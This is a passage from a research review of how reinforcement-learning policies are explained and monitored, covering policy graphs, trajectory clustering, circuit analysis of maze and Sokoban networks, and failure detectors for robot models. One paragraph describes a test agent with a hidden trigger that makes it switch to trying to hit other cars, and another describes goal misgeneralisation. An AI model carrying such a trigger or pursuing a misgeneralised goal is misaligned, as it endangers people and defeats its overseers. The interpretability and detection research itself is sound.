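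*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later versions that highlight the most important nodes or define them by readable statements. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) uses such a graph to infer what a car is trying to do. In one state, the car's score for intending to keep its lane was 0.993. In another, its score for intending to move to the right lane was 0.589, but it braked instead of taking the action the graph recommended for changing lanes. The paper suggests that the car was probably pursuing some other aim the analysis had left out. An added aim could explain away any wrong prediction, so it would need its own test on new drives.

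These graphs can also become too large to read. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) built graphs from 100 episodes of teamwork in four grid worlds, and the graphs had between 265 and 1,274 nodes. They proposed diagrams that show only which tasks must come before others. These had 7 to 20 nodes, but each covered only one episode. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the graphs. Many questions were about how agents divide up their tasks, and the graphs showed each agent separately, so the result may not apply to single agents.

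### Showing people selected trajectories

An analyst can also show people clips of the policy at work. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks the states where the choice of action makes the most difference to the expected reward, and shows a few steps around each. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in the HIGHLIGHTS user study, these clips helped people judge which of three agents performed best. But people can rank agents correctly without being able to predict what any of them will do.

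*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) had participants predict an agent's actions in states left out of a summary of its behaviour. Its simulations suggest that this is difficult because people can generalise from examples in different ways. They might copy the action from similar states, or infer the agent's goal and work out which action would serve it. Predictions were more accurate when the summary had been designed for the method the simulated viewer used, so a summary that helps one person may mislead another.

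*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS clips with written summaries that a language model produced from logs of 50 episodes. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One headed efficiently for its target, one could see only a 3×3 area, and one acted at random. Of the 192 participants, 75.5 per cent preferred the text. But when participants had to choose from three videos the one showing the agent in a summary, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any agent. Those who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers for the agent with the 3×3 view.

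Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. The language model inferred these reasons from a description of the task and logs of observations, actions and rewards, not from the agent's network. Six experts checked the summaries and accepted most of the claims, but for one agent, every expert who judged it rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls".

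The most direct evidence on prediction comes from a second study by Boggess and colleagues, in which 21 people read short written explanations and then predicted what a team of agents would do. Their predictions were significantly better when the explanations included conditions that might matter as well as those that certainly did. No group predicted without an explanation, so we can't tell how much either kind of explanation helped.

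### How many kinds of behaviour there are

The number of clusters can depend more on the settings than on the policy. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a second agent on recordings of the first and collected starting points from which the second earned more reward than the first. They then clustered the first agent's trajectories from those points, merging the most similar ones until the distance between clusters exceeded a cut-off, which they set as a fraction of the largest merging distance.

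| Task | Starts found | Clusters, cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 106 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Mountain Car | 3,752 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-link swing-up | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

Only Mountain Car has a fairly stable number of clusters. At the lowest cut-off, almost every walker trajectory is in a cluster of its own. Chaos may contribute, since two nearly identical starts can soon lead to different postures. Even the Mountain Car result depends on the method. He et al. found three or four kinds of whole trajectory, while Remman and Lekkas, using a different policy, found 17 or 42 kinds of segment.

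He and colleagues measured distance with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two trajectories. This lets them compare runs of different lengths, but it also makes a slow run look like a fast one along the same route, so it could miss the wasted time that Remman and Lekkas were looking for.

Statistical scores don't always determine how many clusters to use. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) grouped 126 combinations of language models and software-engineering tools by how they worked. The silhouette score, which is higher when items are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, was 0.40 for four clusters and 0.32 for five. The paper still used five because the extra distinction has practical implications. That is a sensible reason to summarise the data with five clusters, but it doesn't show that there are five natural kinds.

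Clustering can miss rare behaviour. An analyst can't cluster a failure that never occurred in the rollouts, and one that occurred only once or twice may have too few neighbours to form a cluster. TRACLUS would label such a failure as noise, and Remman and Lekkas's extra step would then put it in a cluster of more common behaviour.

### Testing whether a cluster is real

Clusters should at least reappear when the analysis is repeated. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, repeated a 2023 study that had linked clusters of training trajectories to recognisable behaviours. In a grid world, they confirmed all three behaviours, such as falling into lava, and found them with a second clustering algorithm too. In a submarine game they confirmed only one of three, and in three other environments they found none. They had to write most of the code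 themselves, which may explain some of the differences. With 60 trajectories, all those in a cluster had the same length, but this pattern disappeared with 250.

An analyst could also test a cluster by checking whether it predicts something that wasn't used to form it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) groups the steps of language-model agents into states, then uses each run's path through those states to tell passing runs from failing ones. For a deterministic policy such as Remman and Lekkas's, the car's exact position and speed already determine the rest of the trajectory, so a cluster can't add information and can only give a shorter description that still predicts most of what happens.

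There may therefore be no single correct set of clusters. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes trajectories recorded from several unknown policies and separates any two that could not have come from the same policy, but several groupings may still be valid. Trajectories from a single deterministic policy never conflict in this way, so by this standard they all belong together. A network can also produce distinct phases of behaviour without an explicit rule for switching between them, as *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) found in the movements of a simulated forager.

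*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests clusters by training one copy of a policy on all its recorded behaviour and further copies that each leave out one cluster. For a simulated cheetah rewarded equally for speed and for saving energy, leaving out one cluster raised the speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813. This fits the clips from that cluster, which show small, slow hops, although the paper's discussion describes the result the other way round. Some of the change may come from the retraining, because the copy trained on everything had a speed score about 10 per cent below the original policy's, and the paper reports no control that leaves out random segments instead.

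Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, intervened while the policy was running. They took two failed lunar landings, one where the lander crashed and one where it hovered without landing, and found successful landings that had begun with similar activations. They then planned engine commands to bring the activations close to those from later in the successful runs. The rewards rose from −115 to 241 and from −58 to 228. Steering two successful runs towards the activations of the failed ones made both fail.

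However, the commands also moved the lander. In the first case they slowed its fall and reduced its tilt, which would help whether or not the policy has distinct modes. A stricter test would change the activations without moving the lander.

Researchers could also test a clustering method on an agent whose kinds of behaviour they know in advance. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used such an agent, a simulated driver, to test how well people understood its behaviour. The driver behaved normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane above another car, and then switched to a second policy and tried to hit other cars. Participants had to work out the trigger. A clustering method should separate the driving before the switch from the driving after it, without any information about the two policies.

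## Explaining a policy from its weights and activations

Remman and Lekkas clustered a network's activations without working out what any of them represented. A mechanistic explanation has to identify what the activations represent and predict what happens when someone changes them. Most mechanistic work concerns language models, but researchers have analyzed a few game-playing policies in enough detail to compare the results with evidence from rollouts. Two of the most detailed cases are a network that guides a mouse through mazes and a family of networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

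### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network by rewarding it when its mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese always lay in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When it lies elsewhere, the mouse sometimes walks to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the policy still moves through mazes competently but ends up in the wrong place. In training, heading for the top right always brought the mouse near the cheese, so the reward did little to distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner.

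Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied both the behaviour and the internals of this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has no memory, and only the mouse moves, so in any one maze the mouse's position is the whole state. They ran the network once with the mouse on each free square and drew an arrow there with horizontal component P(right) − P(left) and vertical component P(up) − P(down). The resulting *vector field* shows one step of the flow, averaged over the policy's random choices. In one maze, the arrows lead to the cheese from squares near it and towards the top right from elsewhere. These regions resemble two basins, although a policy that samples its actions can cross from one to the other.

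The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route leads to the cheese and one to the corner. The square where the two routes split is the *decision square*. Mini and colleagues ran the policy in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. The team used logistic regression on three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

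| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps and in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and decision square to cheese in a straight line | 81.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and decision square to cheese in steps | 81.7% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Predictions based on the three distances make over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. The coefficients are all negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach cheese that is further away or further from the corner. They seem to apply to distances measured in standard deviations. If so, the predicted chance of reaching the cheese is 79 per cent when all three distances are average, and 49 per cent when the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner.

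The table gives weak support for the straight-line distance to the cheese, which adds only 0.7 points to a model that already includes the number of steps. A policy that only discounted later rewards would depend on the number of steps, not on how close the cheese looks on the screen. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness also triggers cheese-seeking. But the straight-line distance and the number of steps have a correlation of 0.886, and Peli Grietzer, in a separate post on these statistics, reports that dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy on a second batch of 10,000 runs. The result also varied when Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. The number of steps and the distance from cheese to corner had negative coefficients in all 13, while the straight-line distance to the cheese had a coefficient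 of zero in three and a positive one in another.

The number of steps to the cheese affects the policy's choice at the decision square. Grietzer edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The edits reliably lowered the probability that the mouse's first move from the decision square was towards the cheese. Because this measures only the first move, the result can't be explained by a longer route giving a policy that samples its actions more chances to stray.

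### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The activations about halfway through the network form 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

They tested these channels with *activation patching*, which replaces some activations from one run with those from another. They ran the network on maze A and on maze B, then ran it on A again with B's values in the 11 channels. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in B.

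Across 200 mazes, patching the cheese channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position, but also something else that affects the action. A comparison over all the squares of 30 mazes gave a less clear result. The average change in action probabilities was 1.26 per cent with random cheese positions and 0.88 per cent with matching ones. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Only the cheese channels were sensitive to the cheese's position, but even with matching positions, patching them disturbed the policy more than patching random channels did.

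Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and computed a score for each target square, the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where p_i is the probability of the correct move at step i of t. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers look better than they are. On a 20-step route, a score of 0.695 means that the mouse walks straight to the target with a probability of 0.695²⁰, or about 0.07 per cent, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were much harder to target than squares near it.

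Placing real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than any of the edits. If the network used the cheese's position only in the 11 channels, writing a position into them should have worked about as well. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find.

### Adding and subtracting activations

*Steering* adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the policy runs. Mini and colleagues built a "cheese vector" by recording the activations at the mouse's starting square with the cheese present and subtracting those recorded without it. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Because of how the vector was built, subtracting it at the starting square is the same as removing the cheese, but it might not work once the mouse has moved. In most of 100 mazes, it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards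 the cheese at the decision square.

Adding the vector did not have the opposite effect. This makes sense if the vector marks a location on the network's internal map rather than a general urge to find cheese, because the network already detects the cheese and a second mark adds little. In other mazes, the vector worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector led to the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the image in several mazes, but not in at least one other.

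A "top-right vector" is the difference between the network's activations in a maze and its activations in a version with a path further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector to the activations drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. A vector can therefore be useful for control even when nobody knows exactly what it represents.

### What each reading of the maze network missed

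The regression predicts which mazes will go wrong, but the study of the channels does not. The 11 channels show where the network stores the position of the cheese, but not that the agent is more likely to ignore cheese far from the corner. The network presumably compares cheese and corner in later layers, which Mini and colleagues did not trace.

Rollouts can't easily show whether the mouse passes the cheese because the network fails to detect it or because something else outweighs it. In the published examples, the channels mark the cheese even when it is far from the training region, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, improving detection would not fix the behaviour.

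Observing the policy's behavior also corrected the explanation drawn from its internals, because moving the real cheese showed that the 11 channels were only part of the mechanism. Both analyses depended on someone choosing to move the cheese. In mazes like those used for training, the regression would have had few failures to fit, and the channels would have been harder to distinguish from channels that track the top right.

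### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. It had no simulator of the game to plan with, but it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it had learned to plan.

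The network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels laid out like the board. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, from the 32 numbers stored at each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. It has only 160 weights, too few to compute a solution by itself, and it did far better than a probe given the board instead of the activations. Together, the predicted directions form connected routes from boxes to targets.

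To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. Edits to the first layer gave weaker evidence for boxes, which went the long way in 56.2 per cent of cases, against 31.5 per cent with random vectors.

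Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels instead of hand-made ones. For a probe with weights p and activations h, they changed h by the smallest amount that raised the probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The box probe could redirect a box in at least one safe alternative direction 82.5 per cent of the time, but the probe for the player's movements succeeded only 20.7 per cent of the time. Averaged over all alternative directions, the rates were 49.3 and 7.1 per cent. The player probe still predicted fairly well, with an F-score of 72.3 per cent against 86.4 for the box probe. Information that predicts an action well may therefore have little influence on it, at least in the form that the probe detects. Other work has used plans like these to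 forecast what Sokoban agents will do.

### From probes to weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without probes, because many individual channels each represent one direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They counted 59 such *path channels* among the network's 96 channels, including some that combine directions.

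They tested the labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps and letting the network recompute the values from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent for the path channels and by 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger drop isn't only because there are more path channels. Direct edits to the player-movement channels changed the player's action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits using the earlier probe. The probe had also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

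With the channels labelled, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) could read much of the planning method from the weights:

- The first layers mark squares next to boxes and targets.
- Small sets of weights, which they call *plan extension kernels*, copy a high value to the next square in the same direction. One set extends the path forwards from a box and another extends it backwards from a target.
- Obstacles add negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another path to form.
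- When two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the weights between the two directions left both routes active.

This account explains, in a way that rollouts could not, why the player usually takes the shorter of two routes. The preference is expected, since the player loses 0.1 points for every step in training. The path channels don't store the length of a route, but paths grow by a few squares per tick, so a short route usually connects first and then suppresses the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the player choose the longer route.

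Studying the network's internals also led to a repair for its failures on long paths. The network's final layers accept only boards of the size used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had replaced them with probes to test larger boards. The modified network solved zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however much time it had. The 2025 study multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable and allowed the network to solve a 40×40 level. Researchers can discover from rollouts that a policy fails on long routes, but not which weights to change.

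This is probably the strongest case for reading a policy's internals, but it's incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the papers use "planning" for different claims. Bush and colleagues describe the method as a search that evaluates alternatives. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigned values to whole plans and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in that sense. The 2025 study describes the path channels as playing some of the role of a value function. All three papers conclude that the network stores a future route and acts on it. The main parts of the 2025 account also held for four other networks trained from different random seeds.

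### Why the player paces in circles

Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though each step lowers the score. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five steps. They argue that the player paces to give the network more ticks to complete its plan before making a push it can't undo.

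The probe results support this. At the start of a cycle, the plan's F-score was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, against 0.60 outside cycles. But a worse plan has more room to improve, so faster improvement alone doesn't show that the pacing has a purpose.

Better evidence comes from giving the network time without making it move. In a *thinking step*, the network receives the same board again and the environment ignores its chosen action. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles and raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. In levels that the network could solve only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it had none. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

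Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the player then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which was penalized less than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the player stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Some cycles remained, so a minority may be accidental.

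The network's memory has changed by the time the player returns, so this pacing never forms a closed loop in the joint system of environment and memory that Li and colleagues use. On a flow map that treats the board as the whole state, it could easily look like a trap.

The same network also has real traps. Once a wrong push has made a level unsolvable, the player walks in cycles until time runs out. A few steps of this look just like pacing if an analyst sees only the board positions. The analyst could tell them apart without looking inside the network, by running the episode longer or checking whether the level is still solvable. Giving the network thinking steps doesn't require access to its activations either. Reading the internals additionally shows that the network uses the time to extend and correct a route.

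### Several circuits for one behaviour

A different explanation of the same network might have passed the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in those circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

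Starting from a candidate algorithm gave no unique explanation either. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for hidden units that behaved like the intermediate gates under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 ways in total of matching their gates to hidden units. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, though only up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

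*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of how such ties arise and how to break some of them. Suppose a network copies its input X into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output always equals X. A circuit with only A predicts this perfectly, and so does one with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help. But if someone forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units.

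Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one task, copying a word that had appeared earlier in the text. When they varied how common the words were, the circuits' connections changed. Yet connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. On this evidence, the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two mechanisms.

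That reassurance may not extend to other tasks and methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) obtained different circuits by varying defensible choices in the analysis, and these circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. If policies behave the same way, circuits would be least unique at places like the decision square, where the policy's probability is split between two actions and an explanation would be most useful.

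Circuit findings also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task but overlapped heavily between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

### Coordinates, clusters and circuits

The outside reading also involves choices that the data don't settle. On the line with attractors at −1 and 1, an analyst could record y = eˣ instead of x. The fixed points would be at about 0.37, 1 and 2.72, but the closed-loop map would have the same slopes there, and every starting point would still lead to the same attractor. Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves the basins. *Position* (2026) describes the same freedom for hidden variables inferred from measurements, where replacing a block of variables with an invertible function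 of itself leaves the observed data unchanged.

Some of the freedom in how a circuit is described is equally harmless. If someone renames or rotates the hidden units, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, every intervention on the old units has an exact counterpart on the new ones. The two descriptions lead to the same predictions, although one may be much easier to read.

The number of clusters that Remman and Lekkas found in the same Mountain Car runs depended on how they processed the activations. The rival explanations of the XOR network are similarly ambiguous, because two circuits can name different parts and steps while matching the same outputs. The advantage of circuits is that an intervention can show that one is wrong, as it did for the Sokoban probes. Both the probe and the path channels predicted the player's movements, but edits to the channels changed those movements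 more than twice as often as edits based on the probe.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts behaviour and allows control. But two circuits can agree on every input tested so far and disagree on a new one, which is a problem for predicting failures. In the network with units A and B, suppose an unusual input switches A on by mistake while X is 0. The network gives the wrong answer, and an analyst who had chosen the circuit with only B would have had no reason to expect it.

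## Tests of which signals predict failure

Researchers have so far tested only indirectly whether a policy's basins or its circuits predict more of its failures, because they have compared simpler signals. To get a signal from inside the policy, they usually train a small network to predict failure from its activations, without working out how the policy computes its actions. They compare this with a short simulation of the policy or the actions it sends to a robot, neither of which shows where trajectories eventually settle. Dash's local goal support does predict failure from the flow itself, but Dash didn't compare it with any signal from inside the network.

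### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four agents to play Sokoban and tried to predict what each would do next:

- MuZero plans explicitly. Before each move it tries out sequences of moves in a learned model of the game, then makes the move it has explored most.
- Thinker also searches with a learned model, but it learns how to search instead of following a fixed procedure.
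- DRC is the type of recurrent network whose plans Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues read. It has no model of the game.
- IMPALA, in the version used here, is an ordinary network with no memory and no sign of planning.

For each agent, a predictor was trained on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested on 10,000 others. In one task, it had to predict all of the agent's next five moves, with no credit for getting four right. In the other, a random empty square was painted blue, which did not affect the game, and the predictor had to predict whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps.

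A baseline predictor received only the current board and the agent's current move. Other predictors also received part of the agent's inner state, which was the plan for MuZero (the sequence of moves and boards it had explored most) and Thinker (all the sequences it had tried), and the hidden activations for DRC and IMPALA. With 50,000 moves of training data, adding the plan raised accuracy on MuZero's next five moves from 40 to 87 per cent, and Thinker's plans gave a similar gain. The activations of DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement. For predictions about the blue square, the explicit plans helped significantly, but the activations didn't help at all.

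MuZero's plan is unusually easy to read. It is a short rollout, already in the form of boards and moves, that the agent has run in its own model of the game and tends to follow. Researchers need access to the internals to read it, but they don't have to interpret activations. The jump to 87 per cent is therefore good evidence for looking inside agents that plan this way, but much weaker evidence about networks that don't.

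DRC is closer to the usual problem. Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether its activations helped because they contained a plan or because they described the board in a form that was easier to learn from. The later Sokoban studies found a plan in them. But IMPALA's activations helped too, so the easier description of the board probably explains part of the benefit.

The blue square never affects the reward, and they suggest that the agents therefore ignored it. This explanation is incomplete, because the predictor's input included the square's position. The predictor only had to infer the agent's route from the activations and check whether it crossed the square, but it apparently didn't learn to do this. Similarly, a robot may damage an object that doesn't affect its reward, and predicting this from activations would require combining them with a description of the surroundings.

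### Running the agent in a learned model

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a separate model of the game, ran the agent in it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. This worked better on both tasks than reading the agents' activations or even the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The model was so accurate that the simulated moves nearly always matched the real ones.

This method applies the closed-loop map five times, using a learned copy of the environment T. If the copy were exact and the agent deterministic, a trained predictor would be unnecessary. The method is not entirely external, because simulating DRC from the middle of a level requires either the agent's current memory or a replay of everything it has seen so far.

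Three further settings made the game harder to model. One used a smaller model, another replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing, and the third displayed the player up to one square away from its true position. In one example, the small model's predictions showed a box pushed across a wall and left out the blue square. Accuracy on the next five moves generally fell more for the simulations than for the plans. A plan can remain accurate despite errors in the predicted boards, as long as the agent still follows it, but a simulated agent reacts to those errors and may face boards unlike any it met in training. For predictions about the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

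The comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the agent, because all the plans came from MuZero and Thinker and all the simulations from DRC and IMPALA. Each of the harder settings also had only one trained agent of each type. When the game replaces a quarter of moves at random, the chance that at least one of five moves changes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent, so a single simulated rollout will often be wrong however well the model has learned the rules. An analyst could run many simulations with random replacements and report probabilities, but the model in these tests was deterministic.

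### A failure score from activations

Most robot tests use *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Examples are OpenVLA, GR00T, and π0 with its relatives π0-FAST and π0.5. People give these models many different tasks, so a useful failure detector should also work on tasks the detector wasn't trained on.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) looks for failure in the activations of the policy's last layer. When Gu and colleagues plotted them for π0-FAST in two dimensions, the activations from failing runs of different tasks ended up in the same region. In one run, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

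The detector takes the activations at step t, written e_t, and a small network g turns them into a single number. A function σ squeezes this number to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum so far:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The score therefore always lies between 0 and t. During training, each failed run adds Σ(t − s_t) to the loss and each successful run adds Σ s_t, which pushes the score towards t in failures and towards 0 in successes. This version is called SAFE-MLP. Another version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a small recurrent network that reads the activations in order and outputs a score between 0 and 1:

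s_t = σ(LSTM(e₁, …, e_t))

To decide when to raise an alarm, they use *conformal prediction*. They record the scores of successful runs and set a threshold for each step, high enough that a new successful run should have a probability of at most α of ever crossing one. The user chooses α. The guarantee holds only if the new successful runs resemble the recorded ones.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation on three VLAs and calculated AUC from the highest score in each run. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.780. The best competing method, which compares current activations with stored ones from successes and failures, averaged 0.739. STAC-Single, an action-based method that needs no training, can't run on OpenVLA. In the three settings where it can run, it averaged 0.737, compared with 0.795 for SAFE-MLP.

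SAFE-MLP's lead of almost 6 points (hundredths of AUC) over STAC-Single is uneven. It was slightly behind on π0-FAST, 4 points ahead on π0 and 14 points ahead on SimplerEnv, a benchmark with four tasks for each of two robots, only one of which was unseen per robot. Methods that sample ten actions at every step also beat SAFE on unseen tasks in two settings, but they slow the policy by a factor of 1.5 for π0 and 2.2 for π0-FAST, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step.

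### Disagreement between action chunks

STAC-Single uses the overlap between a policy's successive predictions. Many VLAs output a chunk of actions, the robot executes only the first few, and the policy then outputs a new chunk that overlaps with the rest of the old one. If the two chunks contain different actions for the same future steps, the policy has changed its plan.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) explains the original method, STAC, which samples a batch of chunks each time. A policy that samples its actions may plan to pass an obstacle on the left in one sample and on the right in the next, even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore measures the statistical distance between successive batches over the steps where they overlap, and adds up these distances during the run. STAC-Single saves time by comparing one chunk with the next. *VLA-FAIL* (2026)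 uses a similar measure, scaled by the robot's speed, in a detector that combines both kinds of signal.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, reduce each chunk to two numbers. Let H be the number of actions in a chunk, k the number that the robot executes before the policy plans again, and D the number of coordinates in each action. The action for step t + i, as planned at step t, is a(t+i | t). *Temporal consistency error* measures how much the overlapping parts disagree:

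TCE_t = 1/((H − k)D) · Σ ‖a(t+i | t−k) − a(t+i | t)‖², for i from 0 to H − k − 1

*Action chunk magnitude* measures how large the planned actions are:

ACM_t = √( Σ ‖a(t+i | t)‖² ), for i from 0 to H − 1

Suppose a robot with a single joint plans the movements 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, executes two of them, and then plans 0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3. The old plan for the next two steps was 0.2 and 0.2, and the new one is 0.1 and −0.2. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.16, so TCE is their mean, 0.17/2 = 0.085. ACM uses all four movements in the new plan and is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.48. OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so its TCE compares each action with the previous one.

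At each step, a small recurrent network computes a probability of failure from these two numbers, the share of the time limit that has passed, and a numerical summary of the written instruction. ActProbe uses nothing from the policy except its actions. Like SAFE, it is trained on both successful and failed runs.

Huang and colleagues compared the detectors by their AUC over the first quarter of each run. They trained every detector on the same runs, 50 per task.

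| Policy and benchmark | Tasks | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | STAC-Single | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | Seen | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.653 | 0.801 |
| π0, LIBERO | Unseen | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.652 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Seen | 0.809 | 0.757 | n/a | 0.763 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Unseen | 0.679 | 0.559 | n/a | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | Seen | 0.742 | 0.709 | 0.736 | 0.774 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | Unseen | 0.615 | 0.613 | 0.738 | 0.763 |
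| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | Seen | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.623 | 0.700 |
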